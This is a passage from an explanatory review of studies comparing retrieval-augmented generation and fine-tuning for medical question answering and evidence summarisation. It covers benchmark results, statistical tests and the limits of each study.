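Source quality had the largest effect on Sonar, the weakest version. When it cited a news site, blog or general health portal, its odds of a higher grade halved. Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, the strongest version, showed no significant link between source type and grade. It still improved when its search was restricted, perhaps because the restricted search was more likely to find the relevant guideline.

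The correct answers came from the same approved sites the system searched, so this study has the same open-book advantage. The researchers suggest a harder test, having the system answer questions based on the American guidelines while searching only European ones. A fixed list of sites also requires someone to know in advance where the best evidence is. For the stroke question, a list limited to one organisation's guidelines could leave out a new trial until that organisation updated its advice.

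### What the model already knows

Retrieval adds little when the model already knows the answer. In *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 449 cardiology board-style questions, with and without retrieval from a corpus of 123 guidelines and textbooks. Every model scored higher with retrieval, and the gain was statistically significant for nine of them. Llama-3.1-8B gained 32.6 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 9. GPT-4o gained 4 points and DeepSeek R1, which had the best score without retrieval (86.9%), gained only 1.2, and neither of these gains was significant.

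Llama's gain overstates how much the added knowledge helped. Without retrieval, the model tended to choose option A regardless of the question, and adding passages happened to remove that bias.

In the evaluation by Kim and colleagues, the same two models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o, did slightly worse with retrieval. The difference must therefore come from the rest of the set-up. Tarabanis and colleagues used a small cardiology corpus, while Kim and colleagues used tens of millions of documents. Tarabanis and colleagues also had each model rewrite the question before the search, and they graded multiple-choice answers, which a model can get right even if its explanation contains an error. The two studies differed in too many ways to isolate any one cause.

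A model can score well overall and still lack the particular fact a doctor needs. In the oral cancer study, the gains from retrieval for DeepSeek and GPT-5 on the first 50 questions were small and not statistically significant. On 25 further questions drawn from the guideline's specific recommendations, DeepSeek gained 1.24 points on the five-point scale and GPT-5 gained 0.64. Even a strong model may not reproduce the exact wording or grade of a recommendation in one country's guideline. None of these studies tested a current frontier model, so the gains on common medical knowledge may now be smaller, but a new model would still need to be given any trial published after its training.

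### Factual questions and clinical cases

Retrieval should help most with factual questions that the documents answer. It may help less with clinical cases, which often require combining several facts and applying them to a patient, because there may be no single passage that does this. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence about sources and prior knowledge.

In the neurology study, every version of Perplexity did better on factual questions than on cases, while OpenEvidence showed no significant difference. But cases may be harder, and the study had no condition without retrieval. In the first round of the oral cancer study, GPT-5 with the guideline scored 4.46 on easy questions, against 2.42 to 2.81 for four other models without it. Its lead was smaller on hard questions, where it scored 3.54 against 2.54 to 2.98. The graders could probably recognise its answers,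 though, and GPT-5 may have been a stronger model even without the guideline.

Kim and colleagues found that the search was worse for exam-style cases than for patients' questions, but GPT-4o's answers lost more completeness on patients' questions (about 8%, compared with 3% on exam-style cases).

Sultana and colleagues tested reasoning more directly. A small medical model that chose an option immediately improved from 55.5% to 60.5% with the best retrieval set-up. When asked to reason step by step, the same model scored 59.7% without any documents, and adding retrieval raised its score by only 0.6 points, which was not significant. A simpler retrieval set-up lowered the reasoning model's score to 57.1%. For exam questions, some of the benefit of retrieval may therefore overlap with what a model can work out by reasoning. Many current models reason by default, so studies of models that answer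 immediately may overstate what retrieval adds today.

### When a passage contradicts the model

Sometimes a retrieved passage contradicts what the model learned in training, and either or both may be wrong. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models tend to rely on memory for well-known facts and to follow the passage when they are less confident.

That is sensible for most subjects, but it could be dangerous in medicine when new research overturns a long-standing treatment. The old advice may appear in thousands of documents in the training data and the correction in only a few. The model would then be most confident in the answer that the passage is supposed to correct.

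Models can be very hard to correct with retrieved evidence. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) describes a test of 1,000 general-knowledge questions in which the supplied evidence contradicted the model's remembered answer. A system with plain retrieval resolved only 8.4% of these conflicts. The paper's own method, which included a step for handling conflicting evidence, resolved the most, at 54.2%. GPT-4o made the opposite error in the prolactin case, where it abandoned a correct answer because of a passage that did not apply.

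*Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) also describes models as inconsistent and groups the proposed remedies. Some make the model follow the retrieved passage more closely, and others make it less likely to accept misinformation. Neither approach is right for every medical question. A model that learned about the later stroke trials in training should rely on what it learned if the search returns the 2015 review, but a model whose training ended before those trials should rely on the passages if the search finds them. The right choice depends on the date and quality of the evidence and on whether it fits the patient. An agentic system could search again to check these things.

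Retrieved passages can also contradict one another. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) had five fairly small models use PubMed abstracts to answer standard questions about 1,476 medicines from Australian patient leaflets. They compared answers based on the abstracts most similar to the question with answers based on the abstracts that contradicted one another most. They report that contradictory abstracts reduced the word overlap between the models' answers and the leaflets by 18.2% on average, although the scores they list for the five models give an average reduction of about 12%.

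Even that smaller figure probably overstates the effect of contradiction. The researchers also tested the abstracts that contradicted one another least, and these produced lower scores than the most similar ones. Scores for the most and least contradictory sets differed by only about 3.5%, so much of the fall may have come from using less relevant abstracts. Word overlap is also a crude measure, since an answer can share most of its words with a leaflet and still give the wrong dose.

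In the study, around half or more of the abstracts published from 2010 onwards had high contradiction scores, a larger share than among older ones. An automatic classifier assigned the scores from single pairs of sentences, so some of these contradictions are probably false alarms. Even so, the pattern suggests that restricting a search to recent papers would not remove the disagreements, and a summary would still have to report them.

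## Does training a model on medical text make it better at summarising evidence?

It depends on what the training examples teach. Small models trained on thousands of systematic reviews got better at the task they were trained on, such as extracting data from trial reports or writing a review's conclusion. Models trained for general medical knowledge were usually no better at drawing conclusions from studies than the models they were built from, and some were much worse.

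### How developers build a custom model

In continued pretraining, developers train an existing model on a large amount of medical text, such as PubMed articles. The model learns to predict the next token, as it did in its original training. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from pairs of inputs and desired outputs, such as exam questions with their answers, or the results of a systematic review with its written summary. Both methods normally minimise the same quantity, the cross-entropy loss:

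L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the input (continued pretraining has none), yₜ is the t-th token of the target text, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token. A correct token adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the model gave it 0.1.

Developers can use either method with adapters, which are small sets of new weights added to a model whose original weights stay frozen. A common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, if B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

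Training readily teaches a model format and task skills because every example reinforces them. New facts are harder to teach because a particular trial result may appear only once or twice. Dorfner, Dada and colleagues add in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024) that large AI companies have probably already trained on much of the available medical text, so a research group may have little new text to offer. The training loss also gives no special weight to words that express certainty. In a 100-token conclusion, the "may" in "may reduce" is only one token, so a model can reach a low loss while often omitting it.

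New training can also damage what the model could do before, including its safety behaviour. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Training on medical text has worked well for hospital notes. In *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), researchers trained small models on about 1.2 billion words of notes and then fine-tuned them for individual tasks. One task was to judge whether a doctor's statement followed from a sentence in a patient's notes. A clinical model with 770 million parameters scored 87.2%, compared with 84.9% for a general model of the same size and 86.9% for one about four times as large. But a general model has less to learn from published research, which is edited prose, than from hospital notes, which are full of abbreviations and broken sentences that web text rarely contains.

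### Training on systematic reviews

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the gap between open-source and commercial large language models*, fine-tuned three open models with LoRA, using a dataset of 8,161 pairs from Cochrane reviews. Each input was a review's objective and main results, and each target was its narrative summary. The reviewers had already chosen, appraised and pooled the studies, so the model only had to put the findings into words.

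The main measure was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's summary and the human one. Fine-tuning raised LongT5's score from 14.7 to 24.6, slightly above untuned GPT-3.5 at 23.2. The abstract reports a gain of 9.89 points for the fine-tuned models overall, but this is exactly LongT5's gain, and PRIMERA, another fine-tuned model, gained only 1.6. Mixtral, an open model that the researchers did not fine-tune, reached 25.0 with five examples in its prompt. Much of what LongT5 learned in training may therefore have been a format that a stronger model can learn from a few examples.

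Human evaluators also slightly preferred the fine-tuned summaries, choosing fine-tuned Llama-2 over the untuned version 59.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The untuned models tended to copy the opening sentences and leave out the findings, while the fine-tuned ones reported results or a lack of evidence. Zhang and colleagues warn that fine-tuning did not guarantee truthful summaries.

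*Domain Adaptation for Multi-document Summarisation* (Hewapathirana, de Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared models on a harder task, summarising the individual studies behind a review. Fine-tuning PRIMERA on a dataset of 20,000 reviews raised its ROUGE-L score from 8.1 to 22.6, while the best of four small open models without fine-tuning scored 11.8. An LLM judge also gave PRIMERA a higher average score on 50 summaries, 0.35 out of 1 compared with 0.29 for the best of the others. However, fine-tuning caused mild forgetting, lowering PRIMERA's scores on news articles by 7% to 14%.

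This comparison favours PRIMERA because it was trained on thousands of summaries in the expected style, while the other models had no training on the task and no examples in the prompt. The largest had only about seven billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models.

The published examples also show what ROUGE can miss. One review found that surgery for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, kept more patients free of the condition than a catheter procedure but led to more pacemaker implants. PRIMERA's summary reported no significant difference in major adverse events and called surgery "safe and effective". The researchers counted its statement on adverse events as agreeing with the review, but the summary omitted the pacemaker finding, which a patient choosing between the two would want to know. Another review described "silver-level evidence" for mineral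 baths, and PRIMERA's summary reported the benefit without the evidence grade.

*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes LEADS, a model made by fine-tuning the small open model Mistral-7B on 633,759 examples from 21,335 systematic reviews. LEADS writes search queries, screens studies and extracts data, but it does not write conclusions.

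Training improved the model's searches. With one query per review, LEADS found 24.7% of the publications that the original reviewers had included, compared with 7.2% for Mistral before training and about 21% for the best alternative. Combining ten queries raised its average above 70%. In screening, it performed about as well as GPT-4o, a much larger model.

LEADS had a larger advantage in extracting study characteristics than in extracting trial results. When two annotators checked a sample by hand, LEADS was right on 66.2% of study characteristics, GPT-4o on 59.7% and Mistral without the medical training on 47.8%. For trial results, which matter most to a summary, the figures were 56.7%, 55.7% and 53.2%, so training barely helped and all three models were wrong more than 40% of the time.

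Wang and colleagues also tested LEADS with 16 clinicians and researchers. Participants found 81% of the eligible studies with LEADS, compared with 77% without it, and took 22.6% less time. In data extraction, their accuracy rose from 80% to 85% and they took 26.9% less time. The control group had no AI, so the experiment does not show that LEADS helps more than a general-purpose model would.

General-purpose models have improved since then. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 models without medical fine-tuning performed indistinguishably from experts in structured extraction and appraisal of papers about microbes and cancer. The models still needed to improve at criticising methods and spotting contradictions.

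### MedEvidence: the same studies, different conclusions

MedEvidence, the benchmark by Polzak and colleagues that includes the stroke question, tests whether models reach the same conclusions as expert reviewers when given the same studies, so the models don't have to search for them. Its 284 questions are drawn from Cochrane reviews published between 2014 and 2024. For each question, the model answers whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another, or chooses "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". The annotators kept a question only if studies carrying at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis contained usable numbers. Models received the full text for 114 of the 329 studies and abstracts for the rest.

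The first version, from May 2025, tested 24 models. DeepSeek V3 scored highest with 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. Without the studies, DeepSeek V3 scored 32.4%, so it was using the evidence and not just recalling published reviews.

For comparison, three clinicians each answered 20 questions from the same material, taking about ten minutes per question. Their average score of 71.7% was higher than any model's, but it is based on 60 answers, so the true gap could be much larger or close to zero.

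#### Long inputs, overconfidence and weak studies

Accuracy generally fell as the studies got longer, except for models with more than 100 billion parameters. The number of studies made no clear difference. Even with a single study, no model reached 60% accuracy.

The models rarely answered "uncertain effect", and often chose "no difference" instead. One question compared daily testing with ten days of isolation for pupils who had been in contact with a Covid case. The reviewers judged the effect on infections uncertain because the only trial was missing a lot of test data and gave an imprecise estimate. All 24 models got this wrong. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" based on symptomatic infections alone, although the question covered all infections. A school could take that answer as evidence that testing works as well as isolation.

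Models also relied on weak analyses. In a trial of methylphenidate for fatigue in Parkinson's disease, fatigue fell significantly in the drug group and by a smaller, non-significant amount in the placebo group. DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug reduced fatigue, but a significant change in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ. The Cochrane reviewers compared the groups directly and found no difference.

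The opposite error occurred in a question about bystander resuscitation. None of three trials found a significant difference in survival between continuous chest compressions and compressions with pauses for rescue breaths. A model answered "no difference", but pooling the trials showed a relative benefit of 21% for continuous compressions (confidence interval 1% to 46%). To answer correctly, a model has to pool the results, or run a program that does, instead of counting significant studies.

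The models were more accurate when the evidence was more certain. DeepSeek V3 scored 92.5% when every individual study supported the reviewers' answer and 41.2% when none did. Polzak and colleagues interpret this as a lack of scientific scepticism, though questions are probably harder for anyone when no single study supports the answer. Telling the models to grade each study's design helped five of the weakest, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20 points.

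In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) tested scepticism more severely by reversing the factual claims in the abstracts behind 81 meta-analyses. All seven models wrote coherent false conclusions from them. Scores fell to about 1 out of 5, compared with a best of 3.2 on the true abstracts. The low scores are partly built into the test, because any faithful summary of a false abstract scores badly. Still, a clinician would want a warning when the evidence contradicts well-established findings. BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, gave the true and false conclusions almost identical scores, so there is reason to be cautious about summarisers judged mainly on their similarity to a reference.

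MedEvidence also has weaknesses. DeepSeek V3 lost a mark on a question about newborn care because it put the correct answer in bold type. On the stroke question, it answered "uncertain effect" because some analyses in one of the three trials had favoured the device. This answer was marked wrong, although the later trials suggest the doubt was reasonable.

#### What medical training did to the scores

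MedEvidence compared four medically fine-tuned models with their base models. None scored higher overall than its base model, and most scored lower.

| Base model → medical model | Abstracts only | Full text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 8B → OpenBioLLM 8B | 33.8% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Llama 3.0 70B → OpenBioLLM 70B | 57.7% → 53.1% | 0% → 0% | 29.8% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | 26.9% → 38.5% | 6.3% → 1.6% | 19.3% → 0% |
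| Llama 3.1 70B → HuatuoGPT-o1 70B | 60.0% → 60.0% | 38.1% → 3.2% | 61.4% → 3.5% |

On abstracts, medical training improved one model, left one unchanged and made two worse. Almost all of the larger HuatuoGPT's drop in score came from questions with full-text papers. OpenBioLLM 8B scored zero throughout because it never gave its answer in the required format, and the other three medical models also often gave invalid answers.

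The results therefore show damage to general skills, such as following instructions and handling long documents, more clearly than they show worse judgement of evidence. The set-up accounts for some of this, because the researchers gave the larger HuatuoGPT about an eighth of the input space they gave Llama 3.1, so it more often received the papers in pieces. Whatever the cause, a tool that fails on full papers is of limited use to doctors for summarising them, but developers might be able to repair much of the loss with longer training documents and better instruction training.

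#### Where scores stand now

Polzak and colleagues added one model, GPT-oss-120B, in the version of the study they published in 2026, and DeepSeek V3 still performed best. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so 62% is a poor guide to what current frontier models would score.

Results on related tests suggest that the difficulty has not disappeared. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 were 60–70% accurate on questions from systematic reviews. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports tests of ten models on Chinese-language materials. The models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 out of 1 on knowledge of guidelines, but only 0.182 to 0.447 on real-world laboratory scenarios. In those scenarios, they were fairly good at identifying the clinical information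 (0.770 on average) but poor at matching it to evidence (0.165).

### Medical models on new clinical cases

Dorfner and colleagues tested whether training on medical text helps models with cases they were unlikely to have seen. They used 140 multiple-choice cases from *JAMA* and 347 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM).

| Base model → medical model | JAMA | NEJM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B → OpenBioLLM-70B | 65.0% → 66.4% | 74.6% → 74.1% |
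| Llama 3 8B → OpenBioLLM-8B | 57.1% → 17.9% | 64.3% → 30.0% |
| Llama 2 70B → Med42-70B | 45.7% → 52.9% | 43.5% → 56.5% |
| Llama 2 70B → ClinicalCamel-70B | 45.7% → 49.3% | 43.5% → 38.9% |
| Llama 2 7B → Meditron-7B | 44.3% → 12.9% | 26.8% → 4.9% |
| Mistral 7B → BioMistral-7B | 52.1% → 27.9% | 46.4% → 37.2% |
| Mistral 7B → JSL-MedMNX-7B | 53.6% after, 52.1% before | 46.7% after, 46.4% before |

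The large losses are all in small models. Medical training can help, as Med42 gained 13 points on the NEJM cases, but Llama 3 70B scored even higher without it. Switching to a newer general model may therefore improve results more than medical training on an older one.

The comparison also puts some of the medical models at a disadvantage. Dorfner and colleagues used instruction-trained versions of the base models, but Meditron's developers had started from the raw Llama 2, which had not had this training. Some of Meditron's deficit may therefore reflect a lack of instruction training rather than a loss of skills.

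Other tasks in the study are closer to summarising evidence. One tested whether a model could recognise that a long patient record did not contain the answer to a question. Llama 3 70B scored 91.7% and OpenBioLLM-70B scored 62.9%, even though the two had scored almost the same on the journal cases. In evidence summaries, the same weakness could lead a model to report a result for an outcome that no study had measured.

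Dorfner and colleagues suggest that continued pretraining may cause more forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but they say their data can't confirm this. Their results for OpenBioLLM-8B point the other way. They list it among the models with supervised fine-tuning only, and it lost more than 30 points on both sets of cases.

Clinicians choosing a model today are more likely to compare a small medical model with a large general one. On 2,500 diagnostic cases in *TrustMed-RL* (2026), GPT-5 scored 54.2% and MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, scored 30.4%. The two models differ in too many other ways for the gap in scores to show the effect of medical training.

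### Training for a task and training for knowledge

The results conflict less when grouped by the purpose of the training. LEADS, LongT5 and PRIMERA improved on the tasks they were trained for. OpenBioLLM and HuatuoGPT were trained in medical knowledge and reasoning, but MedEvidence tested them on a different task, reading several papers and judging what the papers show together.

The LEADS study comes closest to comparing the two kinds of training directly. Wang and colleagues tested both LEADS and BioMistral, a medical model, which are built on Mistral 7B. LEADS was better than general-purpose models at extracting data. BioMistral and another medical model were worse than the general-purpose models, probably because developers had fine-tuned these two medical models to answer questions.

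Extra medical knowledge might add little when the studies are in the input, because the task then depends more on reading and weighing them than on recalling medical facts. In *MedMeta*, for example, medical training significantly improved MedGemma's conclusions from memory, according to LLM judges, but not its conclusions from supplied abstracts. A model trained to summarise whatever studies it receives can also handle next year's trials, whereas facts stored in its weights go out of date.

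None of this shows whether training could teach a model to be sceptical of weak evidence. MedEvidence included no model trained on the conclusions of systematic reviews, LEADS does not write conclusions, and the tests of LongT5 and PRIMERA relied heavily on similarity to human summaries. Cochrane reviews would be natural training material because they contain thousands of examples of experts declining to draw a firm conclusion. Reinforcement learning might teach this scepticism better than cross-entropy training, because it can reward a correct final judgement instead of each matching word. Pronesti and colleagues (2025, cited in *AutoForest*, 2026) have used it to train the numerical reasoning needed to infer trial results.

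For now, the case for fine-tuning is strongest when an organisation has one well-defined task, thousands of good examples and a need to run a small model on its own computers. Even then, there are alternatives, such as the system described in *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), which extracts trial data offline with open models. When reviewers correct it, the system updates its written definitions and a knowledge base but not the model's weights, which avoids the risk of forgetting.

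## Which does better on the same base model, retrieval or fine-tuning?

Neither method is consistently better. Fine-tuning did better on US exam questions, retrieval did better on general health questions, and the two were about level on questions about recovery from surgery. None of the studies tested summaries of research literature, so the results are only indirect evidence about the tools doctors use to summarise it.

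### What a fair test needs

If a retrieval system scores 75% in one study and a fine-tuned model scores 70% in another, the gap could come from the base models, the questions, the prompts or the grading. A fair test gives the same questions to four versions of one base model: unchanged, with retrieval, fine-tuned, and with both. Retrieval adds passages to the prompt, but the rest of the prompt should stay the same.

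The fourth version is needed because the two effects may not add up. If the scores are A (unchanged), B (retrieval), C (fine-tuned) and D (both), the interaction between the methods is:

(D − C) − (B − A)

A negative value means that retrieval helps the fine-tuned model less than it helps the base model, perhaps because the fine-tuned model had already learned what the passages contain. A positive value could mean that fine-tuning made the model better at using passages.

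### Exam questions

*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared retrieval with fine-tuning on the same base model, using all 1,273 MedQA test questions. The base model was Gemma 3 4B, a small general-purpose model from Google, and the fine-tuned model was MedGemma 4B, which Google built from it. Both ran in a compressed form suited to a clinic's own computer. The retrieval system searched the explanations accompanying MedMCQA, the set of Indian entrance-exam questions, and supplied up to three passages per question.

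| | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Effect of retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% | +0.9 points |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% | −1.9 points |
| Effect of fine-tuning | +6.8 points | +4.1 points | |

The interaction is −2.7 points. Buskila concludes that small models do better on this test with knowledge in their weights than with knowledge in the prompt.

#### What "significant" rests on

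Because every version answered the same questions, Buskila could use McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions on which two versions differ. Without retrieval, the two models compare like this:

| | MedGemma right | MedGemma wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma right | 447 | 144 |
| Gemma wrong | 231 | 451 |

The 898 questions that both models got right or both got wrong don't help to decide which is better. On the other 375, two equally good models would each win about half, or 187.5. In fact Gemma won 144 and MedGemma won 231. The test statistic is:

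(|144 − 231| − 1)² / (144 + 231) = 86² / 375 = 19.72

The −1 is a continuity correction, which adjusts for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. If the models were equally good, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time and reach 19.72 less than once in 10,000 tests. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the test doesn't show whether it comes from medical knowledge or from practice at exam questions. Buskila did not train MedGemma, so the result also depends on the training examples Google chose.

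Retrieval changed many more individual answers than the totals suggest. It corrected 156 of Gemma's wrong answers but made 145 of its right ones wrong (a statistic of only 0.33). For MedGemma, it corrected 124 and made 148 wrong (1.94). Each version gave almost the same answers when Buskila repeated the test, so random variation explains few of these changes. Slightly different wording in the two prompts may explain some of them. A better search or filter might keep more of the gains and avoid some of the losses, as it did for Kim and colleagues.

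#### A different corpus, a different result

Sultana and colleagues found that retrieval raised the score of a medical model, Med42-8B, by five percentage points on the same MedQA questions. A Gemma 3 model gained less, rising from 55.9% to 58.6%. Their system searched medical textbooks and reranked up to 150 candidate passages, whereas Buskila's searched short exam explanations. The choice of corpus may explain much of the disagreement.

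The two results for Gemma are also compatible. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the effect of retrieval on Gemma, calculated from Buskila's counts, runs from −1.8 to +3.5 points, which includes the 2.7-point gain that Sultana and colleagues found. Their study can't show whether medical training makes retrieval more useful, because Med42 and Gemma have different base models.

Four other medical models also gained nothing, on average, from a single round of retrieval. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, they averaged 67% with and without it, but a multi-step search raised their average to 75%.

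### Questions after surgery

The Mayo Clinic comparison, *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, tested all four versions of a much more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two experts wrote 600 question-and-answer pairs about recovery from surgery. The researchers trained adapters on 450 of them and used the other 150 to choose the best training length and retrieval settings. The retrieval versions searched about 360 pages of patient-education material. Three clinicians then graded answers to 150 test questions without knowing which version had produced each answer.

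| Correct responses | Unchanged | Fine-tuned | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine and emergency questions (120) | 102 | 109 | 110 | 116 |
| Questions unrelated to surgery (30) | 0 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| All questions (150) | 102 (68%) | 139 (92.7%) | 137 (91.3%) | 146 (97.3%) |

The gain from 68% to over 90% comes mostly from the second row, where the correct response was to refuse. The fine-tuned model gave 37 more correct responses than the unchanged model, and 30 of those were refusals. The researchers told the three adapted versions to refuse unrelated questions and gave them wording for it, but they gave the unchanged model only the question. Its score of zero on that row therefore doesn't measure its medical ability.

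The 30 unrelated questions and the 20 emergency questions also appeared word for word in the validation set. The researchers chose the final settings partly by how well the systems handled them, though the models did not train on them. The adapted versions also had emergency instructions that the unchanged model lacked.

#### What holds for routine questions

That leaves the 100 routine questions, on subjects such as pain, diet and wound drains, as the fairest part of the test. The study does not report accuracy on these separately, but the totals give a range of possible scores. The unchanged model made 18 errors on the 120 routine and emergency questions, so its score on routine questions was between 82%, if all the errors were on those, and 100%, if all were on emergencies. By the same reasoning, the lowest possible scores are 89% with fine-tuning, 90% with retrieval and 96% with both.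 The published totals therefore don't show that any of the three approaches improved routine answers.

Across all 120 questions, only the combination of retrieval and fine-tuning did significantly better than the unchanged model. It also answered six more questions correctly than retrieval alone, and the published odds ratio implies that it correctly answered every question that retrieval did. McNemar's statistic for this difference is (6 − 1)² / 6, or 4.17, which is just above the usual threshold for significance. But the researchers made six pairwise comparisons, which raises the risk of a false positive. Correcting for this raised the p-value from about 0.04 to 0.25, so it remains uncertain whether the combination is better than retrieval alone.

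The adapted versions also had an advantage because the researchers drew the training pairs, the reference answers and the retrieval corpus from the same material. An answer based on equally good advice from another hospital could have lost marks. Length may also have affected the marks. The unchanged model averaged 609 words on routine questions and the others between 123 and 181, so graders could probably often guess which answers came from the unchanged model.

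These problems matter less for the comparison between fine-tuning and retrieval, since both had safety instructions and the same sources. The two methods scored 109 and 110 out of 120, but the test was too small to show that they are equally good. Suppose two systems differ on 20% of questions and the better one is right on 60% of those, which makes it four percentage points more accurate overall. A study would need roughly 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

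### Five small models on general health questions

In *Medical LLMs*, Pingua, Sahoo and colleagues (2025) applied fine-tuning, retrieval and the two combined to five small open models. They used MedQuAD, a collection of 47,457 questions and answers from sources such as the US National Institutes of Health, and tested the models on 75 questions about symptoms, diagnoses and treatments. The scores below are ROUGE-L scores out of 100, which measure word overlap with a reference answer.

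| Model | Fine-tuned | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 24.7 | 35.4 | 38.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.7 | 36.8 | 33.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.6 | 34.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.3 | 29.4 | 29.0 |

Retrieval scored higher than fine-tuning for all five models, and the difference was significant for Llama, Phi and Mistral. But the retrieval system searched the training set. When a test question resembled a stored one, the system could copy wording from the stored answer, which would tend to raise its ROUGE-L score. No clinician graded the answers, so the higher scores might reflect a closer match in style rather than better medical content.

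The fine-tuning was also light, with only one pass through the data, and may not have worked well. Pingua and colleagues measured perplexity, where a lower figure means the model predicts the text better. Perplexity fell for three models but rose for Mistral (from 39.7 to 47.8) and Qwen (from 38.2 to 41.2). The comparison of answers did not include the unchanged models, so it can't show whether fine-tuning improved the answers.

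Combining retrieval with fine-tuning gave no consistent benefit over retrieval alone. Across 14 measures, the combination did significantly better on four for Phi and one for Gemma, and significantly worse on three for Mistral. The article describes Mistral's results as small improvements, but its table shows lower scores. With 70 comparisons, three or four would look significant by chance.

### Ways to combine the two

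The simplest combination puts a fine-tuned model into an ordinary retrieval pipeline, as the Mayo Clinic researchers and Pingua and colleagues did. *Optimizing Medical Question-Answering Systems* (2025) describes the same design with two larger open models, Llama 2 13B and Falcon 40B. Both models were trained with LoRA on medical questions and answers, and a separate system supplied passages from medical literature.

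A weakness of this design is that training on questions alone doesn't teach the model to use retrieved passages. Developers can instead include retrieved passages in the training examples, so the model learns to use the relevant ones and ignore the rest. They can also fine-tune another part of the pipeline, such as the filter that Kim and colleagues trained to remove irrelevant passages.

Collaco, Srinivasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Fine-Tuning and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Healthcare AI Systems*, reviewed seven systems that combine the methods and reported that these consistently outperformed either method alone. That claim is too strong, because retrieval alone often did as well or better in one of the seven studies, by Pingua and colleagues, and another study assessed its system only in theory. The reviewers, from the same Mayo Clinic group that ran the postoperative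 study, also acknowledge that few studies tested combined systems against well-matched alternatives.

Two of the seven systems do work closer to summarising evidence. One answers biomedical research questions from BioASQ, a public challenge, and the other drafts clinical trial reports. Collaco and colleagues report that the report-drafting system had a hallucination rate of about 6%, a relative reduction of more than 40% from a system that used prompts alone. That comparison changed both fine-tuning and retrieval, so it can't separate their effects.

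Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026) reached a more cautious conclusion in a larger review of 35 studies, *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models*. They suggested fine-tuning for narrow classification tasks, retrieval for questions that guidelines answer, and combinations for complex tasks. This is a reasonable starting point, but most of the studies tested different methods on different tasks, and the reviewers rated 25 of the 35 at high risk of bias and only one at low risk. One combined system for recognising strokes was 99.0% accurate on cases from its own hospital, but 95.5% and 79.1% on two outside groups.

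#### Fine-tuning the search

Developers can also leave the answering model unchanged and fine-tune the retriever, the embedding model that finds the passages. Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models*, did this with 400,000 documents from a German hospital. A language model wrote questions about short passages from the documents, which gave about 8.8 million pairs for training. The embedding model then learned to give each question a vector close to that of its own passage and far from those of other passages. In simplified form, the loss for question *i* in a batch of *N* pairs is:

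Lᵢ = −log [ exp(s · cos(**q**ᵢ, **p**ᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(**q**ᵢ, **p**ⱼ)) ]

Here **q**ᵢ is the question's vector, **p**ᵢ is the right passage's vector, the sum covers all *N* passages, and s is a fixed scaling number. The loss is low when the right passage is much closer to the question than the others are. Arzideh and colleagues used batches of 1,024, so each question had one right passage and 1,023 wrong ones.

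Training nearly doubled mean average precision, from 0.14 to 0.27 out of 1. This search score is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top of the results. But the answers' scores hardly changed. When the system could search several patients' records, BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, rose from 0.756 to 0.769, and ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, rose from 0.179 to 0.197. When it could search only the relevant patient's records, BERTScore rose from 0.778 to 0.781.

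The size of the search probably explains part of the gap. The search test covered about 174,000 passages, but the first answer test covered only 890, so the original retriever already found much of what it needed. A better retriever might therefore help more with medical literature, where a system may have to search millions of papers. That is a guess, because the study tested only hospital records. A physician also checked 200 of the machine-written training pairs and found that 18% had answers the passage did not support and another 6% had factual or medical errors.

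### Updating, traceability, cost and privacy

When accuracy is this close, the choice may depend on practical differences. The reviews by Collaco and colleagues and Patel and colleagues mainly offer arguments about these differences, without side-by-side measurements.

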